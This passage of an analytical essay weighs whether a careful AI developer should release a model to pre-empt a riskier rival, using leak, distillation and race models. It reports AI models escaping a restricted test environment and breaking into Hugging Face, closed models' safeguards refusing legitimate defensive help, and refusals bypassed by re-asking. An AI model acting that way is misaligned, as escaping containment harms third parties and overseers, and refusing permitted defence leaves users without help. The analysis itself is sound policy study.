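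The leading developers haven't kept all their customers, either. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter is a service that sends requests to many different models, so its customers shop around, and the figure doesn't describe the whole market. But American companies released one leading model after another during those 18 months, and the releases didn't keep OpenRouter's customers from using Chinese models.

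Price is probably a large part of the reason. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic had built its revenue on. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer will struggle to deprive its rivals of customers with a safer system that costs many times as much as theirs.

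Competition may have changed how some rivals release their models, even if it hasn't stopped them from building. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models but kept those of Muse Spark closed, and Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. RedMonk suggested that one cause may be that open models are hard to make money from. If so, commercial pressure has made these systems slightly less dangerous by leaving their developers in control of them.

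Restricting chips looks like a better way to delay a rival than a release. 80,000 Hours argued that China keeps pace only with American help, above all American chips. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the US government had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. One of those companies, Zhipu, had reportedly postponed releases as a result. The article suggested that China's lag might grow to nine months, partly because American companies were also making their models harder to copy.

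Suppose that chip controls cut the chance of the rival building its system from 80% to 60%. The risk from holding back is then 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%. That is lower than the 19.25% the engineers hoped for from a successful release, and it includes none of the 5% risk from their own system. This complicates the argument for release, because the controls lower the risk without anyone releasing a safer system.

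### Rules that the rival has to follow

A safer system could also make regulation easier. A rule that every powerful system must pass a certain test is much easier to defend once a system on the market has passed it, which shows that passing is possible. But the rule stops or delays the rival only if the law covers that company and somebody enforces it.

In 2026 the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly left out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The White House did threaten Chinese developers with sanctions in July, and hinted that it might ban American companies from using their models. According to @IT, the threat was prompted by the release of Kimi K3 and a suspicion that Chinese companies were copying American models, so this isn't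 a case of a safer system showing regulators what was possible. Within days, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

A developer that asks for rules its own system already meets will also face questions about its motives, and this suspicion can delay a sensible rule as easily as a self-serving one. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, accepted that many people in the companies sincerely hold their views on safety. But he noted that the companies were vulnerable to cheaper competitors, and he warned against letting them form a "safety cartel".

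### Defending against the rival's system

Defensive deployment, which weakens the rival's system without stopping it, has better evidence behind it than the other mechanisms.

The clearest case is finding security holes. Users have a capable model search widely used software for holes and report what it finds to the maintainers, who write fixes for everyone else to install. A dangerous system that arrives later then has fewer ways in. The fixes must be installed before that system arrives, so defenders have only as long as the lag between developers, which AISI describes as "preparation time".

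Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in their software in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic had announced in April that this model could find such flaws by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to fix bugs ahead of its public release. The timing suggests that AI caused the increase, although the number of disclosed flaws doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Because the partners could start work before the public release, at least part of the benefit came from limited access.

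Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn such fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Papadatos of the organisation SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, similarly warned that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

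A careful developer's precautions can also prevent its model from helping defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It got help instead from GLM-5.2, a less restricted model from the sort of developer usually treated as the rival in this argument.

To get the rival risk below the 25% break-even point, such defences would have to prevent more than one in six of the catastrophes that the rival's system would otherwise cause. Patching helps only where the system has to break into computers. If half the possible catastrophes require this, patching has to prevent more than a third of that half. This seems possible, but we can't judge from a record month for bug reports how close anyone is to it.

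Safer systems could also help monitor dangerous projects or speed up safety research. Monitoring works only if someone can act on what it finds, which brings back the problem of regulation. Safety research helps only if the rival adopts the results, which is most likely for methods that take few resources to adopt or also make a system more useful.

Adoption looks poor so far, at least for safeguards against misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. However, Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI.

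### Two readings of a short lag

People draw opposite conclusions from a lag of a few months. Some conclude that rivals will arrive soon whatever the leader does, so a release displaces very little. Others conclude that holding back gains very little time, so careful developers should stay in front and use their position to shape norms and build defences. AI companies often make this second argument for themselves. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, applied it to countries when he said that the US was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

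The two sides agree that the rival will probably build its system anyway. Anyone who uses this to argue for staying in front can't also count stopping the rival as a benefit, and has to show that the rival's system will become less dangerous. The reduction needed depends on the risk of the developer's own system. The engineers need the rival's risk to fall by five percentage points, but would need a fall of only one point if their own risk were 1%. The argument is therefore fairly good for releasing a very safe system, but much weaker for releasing the engineers' system as it stands.

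Both sides may also be wrong to treat the lag as fixed. Open-weight developers could stay the same distance behind the leaders by working independently or by copying them, and the difference would show when a leader slowed down. If they keep up partly by copying, a leader that holds back will slow them down as well, and c is lower than the lag suggests.

Several observations would help settle whether a release displaces rival systems. When a leading company withholds a model for some months, its followers may slow down too, or they may catch up, which would suggest that they can progress on their own. After a major release, researchers could check whether rivals that depend on the same customers and investors cut their plans more than state-funded rivals do. If neither group changes its plans, the release has caused little displacement. The new chip rules provide another test, but their effect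 is hard to isolate because American companies strengthened their defences against copying at about the same time.

The claim about defences can't be tested until an open-weight model reaches the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and the engineers have to decide before then. The head start will have been useful if that model's attacks succeed much less often against software that defenders have already searched and patched than against similar software that nobody has searched. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match that jump.

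## Leaks, theft and copying

The comparison so far assumes that only the engineers run their system. If someone else obtains a copy, they decide how to use it, and the engineers' 5% is no longer a measure of the danger.

Some of a system's safety comes from its training, which may teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and some from its developer's control over access and use. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained system without those controls. They can also train it further, which may remove its refusals.

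Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some idea of how much the controls matter. Between December 2025 and August 2026 the company caught spies, extortion gangs and fraudsters using its Claude models, and it disrupted their operations. It could see what they were doing because their requests went through its own service. Had they been running a stolen copy on their own computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to look at and nothing to switch off. (Its controls are far from perfect. One attacker used somebody else's AI access key for about three weeks to go after new victims.)

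### Adding leaks to the sum

Let k be the probability that the system or the methods behind it reach someone who would not otherwise have had them. Let s be the probability that the resulting copy causes a catastrophe. After a release, a catastrophe could come from the developer's system, the rival's system or the copy.

$$R_{\text{release}} = 1-(1-p)(1-d\,q)(1-k\,s)$$

Without leaks, the engineers hoped to cut the total risk from 24% to 19.25%. To keep it below 24%, they need

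$$1-k\,s > \frac{0.76}{0.95 \times 0.85} \approx 0.941$$

Release is no longer the better choice once k × s exceeds about 5.9%. If a copy is as dangerous as the rival's system would be, s is 30%, and the threshold for k, the leak probability, is about 20%.

| Copy risk (s) | Leak probability (k) at which release stops paying |
|---|---|
| 5%, as safe as the original | None, since release stays ahead even if a leak is certain |
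| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 12% |

Most of the harm from a leak comes from the safety that the copy loses. If copies were as safe as the original, as in the first row, a leak that was certain to happen would raise the total only to 23.3%.

The formula again treats the failures as independent, which is odd for a copy that shares the original's flaws, but this makes little difference here. If the copy fails whenever the original does, and s is still 30%, the limit on k rises only from 20% to 22%, because most of the copy's danger doesn't come from the original's flaws.

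Small leaks also add up. Suppose the engineers see a 10% chance that someone steals the weights and runs a copy with a 30% risk, which contributes 3%. They are also certain that someone will make a much weaker imitation, with a 3% risk. Release would still be clearly the better option with either leak alone, but together they push the total risk just past 24%.

### Four ways for a system to get out

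| Channel | What the recipient gets | Does it require a release? | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A complete working copy | No | Almost nothing, and it may not notice the theft |
| Open release of weights | A complete working copy, for anyone | Yes | Nothing, once people have downloaded them |
| Distillation | An imitation of some abilities | Yes, though limited access is enough | It can ban accounts, but can't recover the answers they collected |
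| Spread of methods | Knowledge of how to build such a system | No | Nothing, though the knowledge loses value as others discover it |

With an open release, k is 100% by definition. The engineers would have to believe that the combined risk from all the copies in other people's hands was below 5.9%, which is barely more than the risk from the copy they run themselves. They can't believe that if much of their system's safety comes from careful operation.

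Theft is different because it can happen to a system that nobody has released. Suppose the engineers finish their system, keep it in-house and still face a 10% chance of theft. With s at 30%, holding back now carries a 26.3% risk, not counting the other dangers of using the system internally. Release would still be the safer choice as long as it raised the leak probability to no more than 29%.

For a company in this position, releasing the system adds little to the danger of theft. The company created that danger by building the system, and should have counted it then. The engineers in the example are a few weeks from finishing, so they can still count all of it.

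A release can also make theft and the spread of methods more likely. A company with millions of customers will probably keep the weights on more machines and give more staff access to them. Outsiders can sometimes work out how a system was made by studying its answers or timing them.

### When the recipient would have had one anyway

The leak term covers harm done by people who would otherwise have had no comparable system. If the less careful developer gets the copy, some of the harm would have happened even without the leak.

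After a release, the rival has a 50% chance of building its own system, so a copy stolen by the rival matters only in the other half of cases. In effect the leak raises d, and the engineers can tolerate any d up to two-thirds. If the copy and the rival's own system are equally dangerous, the probability of a leak to the rival can be as high as one in three before release becomes the worse choice. If the copy would go to a stranger instead, the limit is about one in five.

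Timing matters for the same reason. Suppose the leak goes to a third company that is certain to finish an equal system eight months later anyway. If that system carries a 30% risk spread evenly over two years, 20 percentage points fall in the last 16 months, when the company would have had the system without the leak. The leak adds only the 10 points from the first eight months, so its probability could reach about 47% before it reversed the verdict. Since followers are often only months behind, the risk from many leaks should be discounted in this way.

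The discount is too large if the first months are the most dangerous. A copy that gets out on the first day takes away the defenders' head start, whereas a year later they might already have closed most of the security holes.

A leak could do some good. Suppose the rival is certain to steal the engineers' system, runs it without their controls at a 20% risk, and abandons its own more dangerous one. The total risk is then 24%, no worse than if the engineers had held back, and anything that made the copy safer would lower the total. But the rival could also use the stolen system to speed up work on its next one.

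### Stolen weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. LLaMA was much too weak to cause a catastrophe, and Meta deliberately published its successor's weights that July. But the leak shows that when a limited release gives people the weights themselves, a single recipient can turn it into an open release, carelessly or on purpose.

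Weights that a company keeps in-house can still be stolen. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a report for the research organisation RAND on how to prevent such theft. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, the report lists 38 distinct ways of attacking and defines five levels of security to match increasingly capable attackers. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against crime syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 against a state that has made the company its top target.

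Companies don't publish their security levels, so it is hard to tell how much they have improved since then. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but that this would probably become rarer.

Developers have probably made progress at the lower levels of the RAND security scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the scale from weights to methods and thought that most leading developers might already be taking the measures required at those levels. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, called for a national effort to reach the top level, which suggests that companies had not yet reached it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only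 a first revision of the detailed requirements for that level.

The engineers should probably assume that they can keep out most criminals but not a determined government. If such a government backs their rival, theft gives the rival another way to get the kind of system that the release was supposed to discourage it from building.

The thief may also be an AI system. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they first escaped a restricted test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, the break-in gave access to a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials. That is much less serious than stealing a leading model. But one of the models was unreleased, so a developer can't avoid this danger just by keeping a system in-house.

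### Copying through ordinary access

Distillation is the channel with the most evidence, although much of it comes from the companies that say they were targeted. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million exchanges from MiniMax and only about 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

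In September CyberScoop reported that Anthropic was now accusing seven Chinese developers. The largest campaign, by people affiliated with Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

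At the end of that month OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accusation in the context of growing tension between Washington and Beijing. OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

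Anthropic made its February attributions itself, from network addresses, account details and similar clues, and said that other companies had seen the same behaviour in some cases. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later backed the general charge in a joint advisory. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the agencies said Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry denied the charge and said that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models.

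The weakest evidence is for the most recent claim, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The claim comes from anonymous sources. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* pointed out that no independent party had published server logs, account records or training data to support it, and that two models can give similar answers without one having copied the other.

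The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which would hurt its Chinese competitors. That's no reason to think the findings are false, but it is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability passed between the models, because one well-chosen set of questions might teach a model more than a million routine ones.

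Whatever the true scale of distillation, a developer that releases a leading model to the public should expect people to try to distil it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The engineers can therefore set the probability of an attempt close to 100%, but what the copier would gain is uncertain.

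A copied model may be much less capable than the original. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a memo accusing China of industrial-scale copying that the copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American systems. He also suggested that their models might fare worse as defences improved. But Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the models they imitate. A weaker system without safeguards could be more or less dangerous than a stronger one with them, depending on whether it lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe.

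For the engineers, the most likely copier is the rival, which already has the staff and chips to use what it collects. In that case, distillation mainly makes the rival's own system cheaper and quicker to build. The American agencies claim that it cuts both the cost and the time significantly. A release might draw away enough customers to reduce d to 50%, but also give the rival such good training material that d rises back above two-thirds, in which case the release would fail in its aim of forestalling the rival.

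Copying also affects the risk of holding back. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. If the engineers' rival also depends on copying, c is below 80%. If c were 64%, holding back would carry the same 19.25% risk that the engineers hoped to achieve by releasing. A developer can't easily claim both that its rivals depend on copying its models and that they would build the same system without those models.

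The more careful developer could reply that its rival would copy someone else. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, and the anonymous sources behind the Astra story said that the Chinese developers had turned to OpenAI as a result. If so, a company achieves little by holding back its model while another leading model is easy to copy, and good defences partly shift the copying to other companies.

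Restricting access to a model doesn't wholly prevent copying. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that copiers have also been buying logs of other people's conversations with the models. Those people used legitimate accounts, so there was no suspicious account to ban. In a small release to trusted customers, the developer could at least find out who was selling the logs.

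### Methods, and the people who know them

Methods are harder to guard than weights because a new way of training a model may exist in code, in a slide presentation and in the heads of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that some of the most valuable ideas are also among the simplest, so one could leak in a conversation at a party. The 20 experts they consulted rated personal contacts and other human weaknesses as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of ability.

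Some of this is theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But an employee who moves to a competitor can bring a good idea of what works and what is a waste of time without stealing anything.

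A thief can use stolen weights at once. A leaked or stolen method is of little use to a lone criminal, because applying it takes computers, data and skilled staff. A well-funded rival has these, and can apply the method to every system it builds from then on.

New methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If the engineers have kept up that pace during their eight-month lead, a rival that learned all their new methods could get the same results with half the chips. This would undo much of what chip controls are meant to achieve.

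Strict secrecy is possible, but it's slow to set up and unpleasant to work under. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need help from the government, but the engineers have eight months. The same restrictions would also make it harder for their safety researchers to talk to each other and to people outside.

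### What to share

Karnofsky advised careful developers to share widely what they know about the dangers of AI and about safety techniques that have worked, but to be more selective with demonstrations of what their systems can do, which may spur others on. He advised against sharing weights, or any code that would let a hacker deploy a dangerous system. He suspected that ordinary commercial security would not be enough to protect these, since a business normally doesn't plan to resist a state's intelligence service.

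He acknowledged that knowledge of how to make AI safe overlaps with knowledge of how to make it powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, is one example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used it to illustrate the value of a stolen method, since anyone who obtained it before publication could have made every language model they trained better behaved and much more useful. A company that shared it to make other developers' models better behaved would also have helped make those models more useful.

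The engineers can include this in their model. Suppose they have released their system and are considering publishing a safety method that would cut the rival risk from 30% to 25% but also make the rival's system easier to build, raising d from 50% to 60%. The rival contributes a 15% risk either way, because 0.50 × 0.30 equals 0.60 × 0.25. Publishing therefore helps only if d rises by less than 10 percentage points. Even then, the method might help another company that had not been in the race.

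Two things could favour publishing a safety method. The developer gives away very little by sharing a method that others are about to discover for themselves. Sharing a method that also makes a system more useful is dangerous, but it may also help, because a careless rival is more likely to adopt such a method.

Karnofsky suggested that developers share such methods with other careful companies but not publish them. This leaves open who counts as careful, and every company would presumably call itself careful. It also doesn't help with the engineers' immediate problem, because they would exclude the company that most needs their safety methods. Karnofsky wanted developers to practise making these judgements case by case, and he expected the early attempts to be clumsy. Publication is irreversible, which is a reason to wait when in doubt, but a safety method is much less useful to the rival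 if it arrives after the rival has finished training its system.

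## How rivals respond to a release

Most of the calculations so far have kept the danger of the rival's system at 30%, whatever the engineers do. But a release may change how carefully the rival works. It may frighten the rival into hurrying and taking less care, or the rival may copy the engineers' safety practices, which would make its system less dangerous. The release may also draw in other developers by proving that such a system is possible.

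With the engineers' own risk at 5%, the total risk after a release is below 24% only if

$$d\,q < 0.20$$

The release lowers the total risk only if the chance that the rival builds its system, multiplied by the risk of that system, stays below 20%. The engineers hope for a 50% chance and a 30% risk, which multiply to 15%. If haste raises the risk of the rival's system to 40%, the result is 20% and the release no longer lowers the total.

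| What the rival does after the release | d | q | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the engineers hope | 50% | 30% | 19.25% |
| Copies some safety practices | 50% | 20% | 14.5% |
| Hurries a little | 50% | 35% | 21.6% |
| Hurries more | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| Hurries a little and is harder to deter | 60% | 35% | 24.95% |
| Takes the same care but becomes keener to build | 90% | 30% | 30.65% |

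The rival could raise its risk of causing a catastrophe from 30% to 40% just by skipping its last round of testing, if that round normally prevents a quarter of the catastrophes its system would otherwise cause.

The average risk can also rise even if no one hurries, because a release is most likely to deter the more cautious rivals. Suppose the engineers don't know what sort of company they face. In half of the 80%, the rival is fairly cautious and its system carries a 20% risk, and in the other half it is reckless and the risk is 40%. If the release removes 30 percentage points, all from the cautious half, the remaining systems carry an average risk of 36%. The total risk is then 22.1%, so most of the expected benefit is lost.

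The engineers may hurry too, since an early release is most likely to deter the rival. If rushing doubled their own risk to 10%, the total risk would be 23.5% even with the rival deterred as they hope.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 hurried Google, which had a comparable language model but had largely kept it in-house. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later, with an advertisement in which Bard made a mistake about the James Webb telescope. Google already knew that such a model was possible, but ChatGPT's release showed that the public wanted one and probably shortened the time Google was prepared to wait. This is only one case, and neither system could have caused a catastrophe.

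A release may also bring in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. The calculation is the same as for a leak to a stranger: if a newcomer's system would carry a 30% risk, the release stops being worthwhile once it has about a one in five chance of attracting such a newcomer. Followers have an easier job than leaders, partly because the leader has already borne the expense of finding out what works. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also cites an argument that returns to extra computing power and data diminish, so pushing the frontier forward costs more than catching up with it.

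### A race that only the first team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety competing teams would give up if only the first AI mattered. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

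The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, the teams' capabilities are usually far apart and taking more risk seldom changes who wins, but when μ is close to 0, almost any team can win by taking enough risk.

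The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

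$$\text{safety level} = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or when safety is complete, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the safety level is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Adding teams or enmity makes this worse.

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The leader is sure to win, and only has to cut safety enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. When the leader's safety level is itself 0.3, the runner-up could win only with an AI that was certain to cause a disaster, so it doesn't try. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

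In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take more risks than strong ones. Putting some numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
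| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the outcome is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, a result they found surprising. A team without this information has to choose a level of safety that suits an average race. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead.

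This matters for a release because a rival can learn a good deal from a product on sale about how far ahead its maker is. Real companies test their own models all the time, so they can't be in the first column. A release moves them from something like the second column towards the third, which can help or hurt. It helps when enmity is low and risk-taking counts for a lot, as in the last row.

The effect of a release also depends on the size of the lead. In the full-information version of the model, a leader whose lead is larger than e takes every precaution, since nobody can profitably catch up. An early release might therefore ease the race if it reveals a large lead, but make both sides more reckless if it reveals a narrow one. The engineers would need to know whether their eight months is a large lead or a narrow one, and they can't learn this from the model because it doesn't measure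 capability in months.

The model also leaves out the developers' main reason for releasing. In it, all the teams are equally good at turning precautions into safety, and the first AI ends the race, so a second, more dangerous system never arrives.

### Removing the all-or-nothing step

In Armstrong and colleagues' contest, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. If a team just behind the leader can move ahead by sacrificing a tiny amount of safety, it turns certain defeat into certain victory, so the sacrifice is nearly always worth making for that team.

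*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a blog post based largely on work done with Nuño Sempere, models two developers that divide their resources between safety and speed. Spending more on speed raises a developer's chance of winning gradually rather than abruptly, and the slower developer may still win by luck.

Let f be your chance of winning and g the chance that your AI is safe if you win. Let g′ be the chance that the rival's AI is safe if the rival wins. You value your own safe AI at a, the rival's safe AI at b, and an unsafe AI at 0. Then

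$$\text{expected value} = a\,f\,g + b\,(1-f)\,g'$$

Suppose you move a little money from safety to speed, so that f rises by Δf and g falls by Δg. You gain Δf × (ag − bg′) because you now win some races that the rival would have won. You lose af × Δg because your AI is less safe in the races you would have won anyway. The move is worthwhile only if the loss is smaller than the gain. Dividing both by agΔf gives

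$$\frac{\Delta g / g}{\Delta f / f} < 1 - \frac{b\,g'}{a\,g}$$

The left side is the relative fall in your chance of being safe, divided by the relative rise in your chance of winning. The right side is the relative loss, which is the share of the value of your own victory that you would lose if the rival won instead.

Suppose your AI would be safe with probability 90% and the rival's with probability 60%, and you value a safe AI equally whoever builds it. The right-hand side is then 1 − 60/90, or one third. If moving faster would raise your chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative rise of one tenth, you can accept a relative fall in safety of at most about one thirtieth, from 90% to about 87%.

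If you placed no value on the rival's success, you could let your own safety drop to about 82%. If you valued the rival's success as much as your own and thought the rival exactly as safe as you are, you shouldn't give up any safety. You should slow down if the rival is safer.

By the same calculation, the engineers, whose system is 95% safe while the rival's is 70% safe, could accept a rise in their own risk from 5% to about 7% for the same improvement in their chances of winning. So a careful developer has some reason to hurry, but much less than in the earlier model, because hurrying makes its system less safe and so reduces the benefit of beating the rival.

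The post's "reckless rivals" example uses the chance of being safe where it should use the chance of winning, so its answer depends on how safe you are. In this example, the rival is very likely to win and very likely to produce an unsafe AI. As you shift resources towards speed, your chance of winning rises linearly to one half, which you reach when you are exactly as reckless as the rival, while your chance of being safe falls linearly to the rival's level.

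A reader pointed this out in the comments and the post's author agreed. On the corrected sum, you should shift towards speed only if

$$\frac{f}{\tfrac12 - f} < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f < \tfrac14$$

The rival's recklessness makes no difference because two effects cancel out. A more reckless rival makes winning more important, but each step towards its methods also gives up more safety.

For instance, take a developer that is 95% safe but has only a 10% chance of beating a rival that is 70% safe. The chance of a good outcome is 72.5%. The developer's best response is to cut corners until its chance of winning reaches 25%. This lowers its safety to about 86% but raises the chance of a good outcome to 73.9%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. Copying the rival completely would reduce that chance to 70%, which is worse than not cutting corners at all.

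These numbers depend on the straight lines, which were chosen for convenience. The model also has only one prize and one moment of decision. Another commenter thought hundreds of rounds would be more realistic, with a developer gaining money and power in each round in proportion to its total investment in capability. A company with nothing profitable to show can't pay for a large research team, so it may have to hurry long before the final race begins.

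According to a newsletter summary of the post, the post also explains the danger of information better than Armstrong and colleagues had. Uncertainty about the other teams blurs the cliff, so information about them sharpens it again. If the real world has few such cliffs, because nobody knows who will win and companies can earn plenty from second place, more information about rivals probably does little harm.

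### When both sides share the catastrophe

Tan (2026) argued in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of even a very large catastrophe won't make both companies wait if they would suffer equally from it whichever of them caused it.

Two players are ready to deploy an extremely powerful AI. Whoever goes first pays a cost I, and with probability π the AI works as intended and brings a prize V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses L. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

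$$\text{first} = \pi V - (1-\pi)L - I$$

$$\text{second} = -(1-\pi)L$$

The expected loss from the catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is larger than I, however large L is.

Suppose the prize is 10, the cost is 1, the AI works with probability 70%, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The first player can expect 7 − 30 − 1, or −24, and the second can expect −30. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather be first than second. If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the payoffs would be −294 and −300, and the advantage of going first would still be 6.

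Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes large enough to make players race but too small to justify the expected loss. The region gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse. In this model, a player that waits faces the same danger as one that deploys, whereas under nuclear deterrence a state that doesn't strike first may well avoid a war.

That result depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same level of safety. Under a slightly weaker assumption, the size of the loss from a catastrophe affects the decision again. Suppose, as in the engineers' example, there is a 20% chance that the rival never builds its system. Waiting then has an expected payoff of 0.80 × −30 = −24, the same as going first. If the loss from a catastrophe were any greater than 100, waiting would be better. The result therefore applies best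 in the last few days before two evenly matched companies deploy, and less well to a company that is eight months ahead.

The engineers don't think the two systems are equally safe, either. When a player believes its own AI is safer, the model adds what Tan calls a "saviour premium" to the value of going first:

$$L \times (\pi_{\text{own}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

With probabilities of 95% and 70% and a loss of 100, the premium is 25. This is another form of the release argument. A larger catastrophe raises the premium, so as long as each player believes that the other is more careless, the players who fear AI most will race hardest.

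But the premium is too large for the engineers, because it assumes that their release ends the race. They expect the rival to build anyway half the time if they release, and they think it might not build even if they wait. By their estimates, a release lowers the total risk by only 4.75 percentage points, so that would be the premium.

One remedy is to make only the first player pay an extra penalty if its AI fails. Unlike a loss that both players bear, this penalty doesn't cancel out. In the example, a penalty of just over 20 would make waiting the better choice. The penalty would have to be 2L to make players wait as long as a planner who cared about both of them would like, because the planner counts both players' losses.

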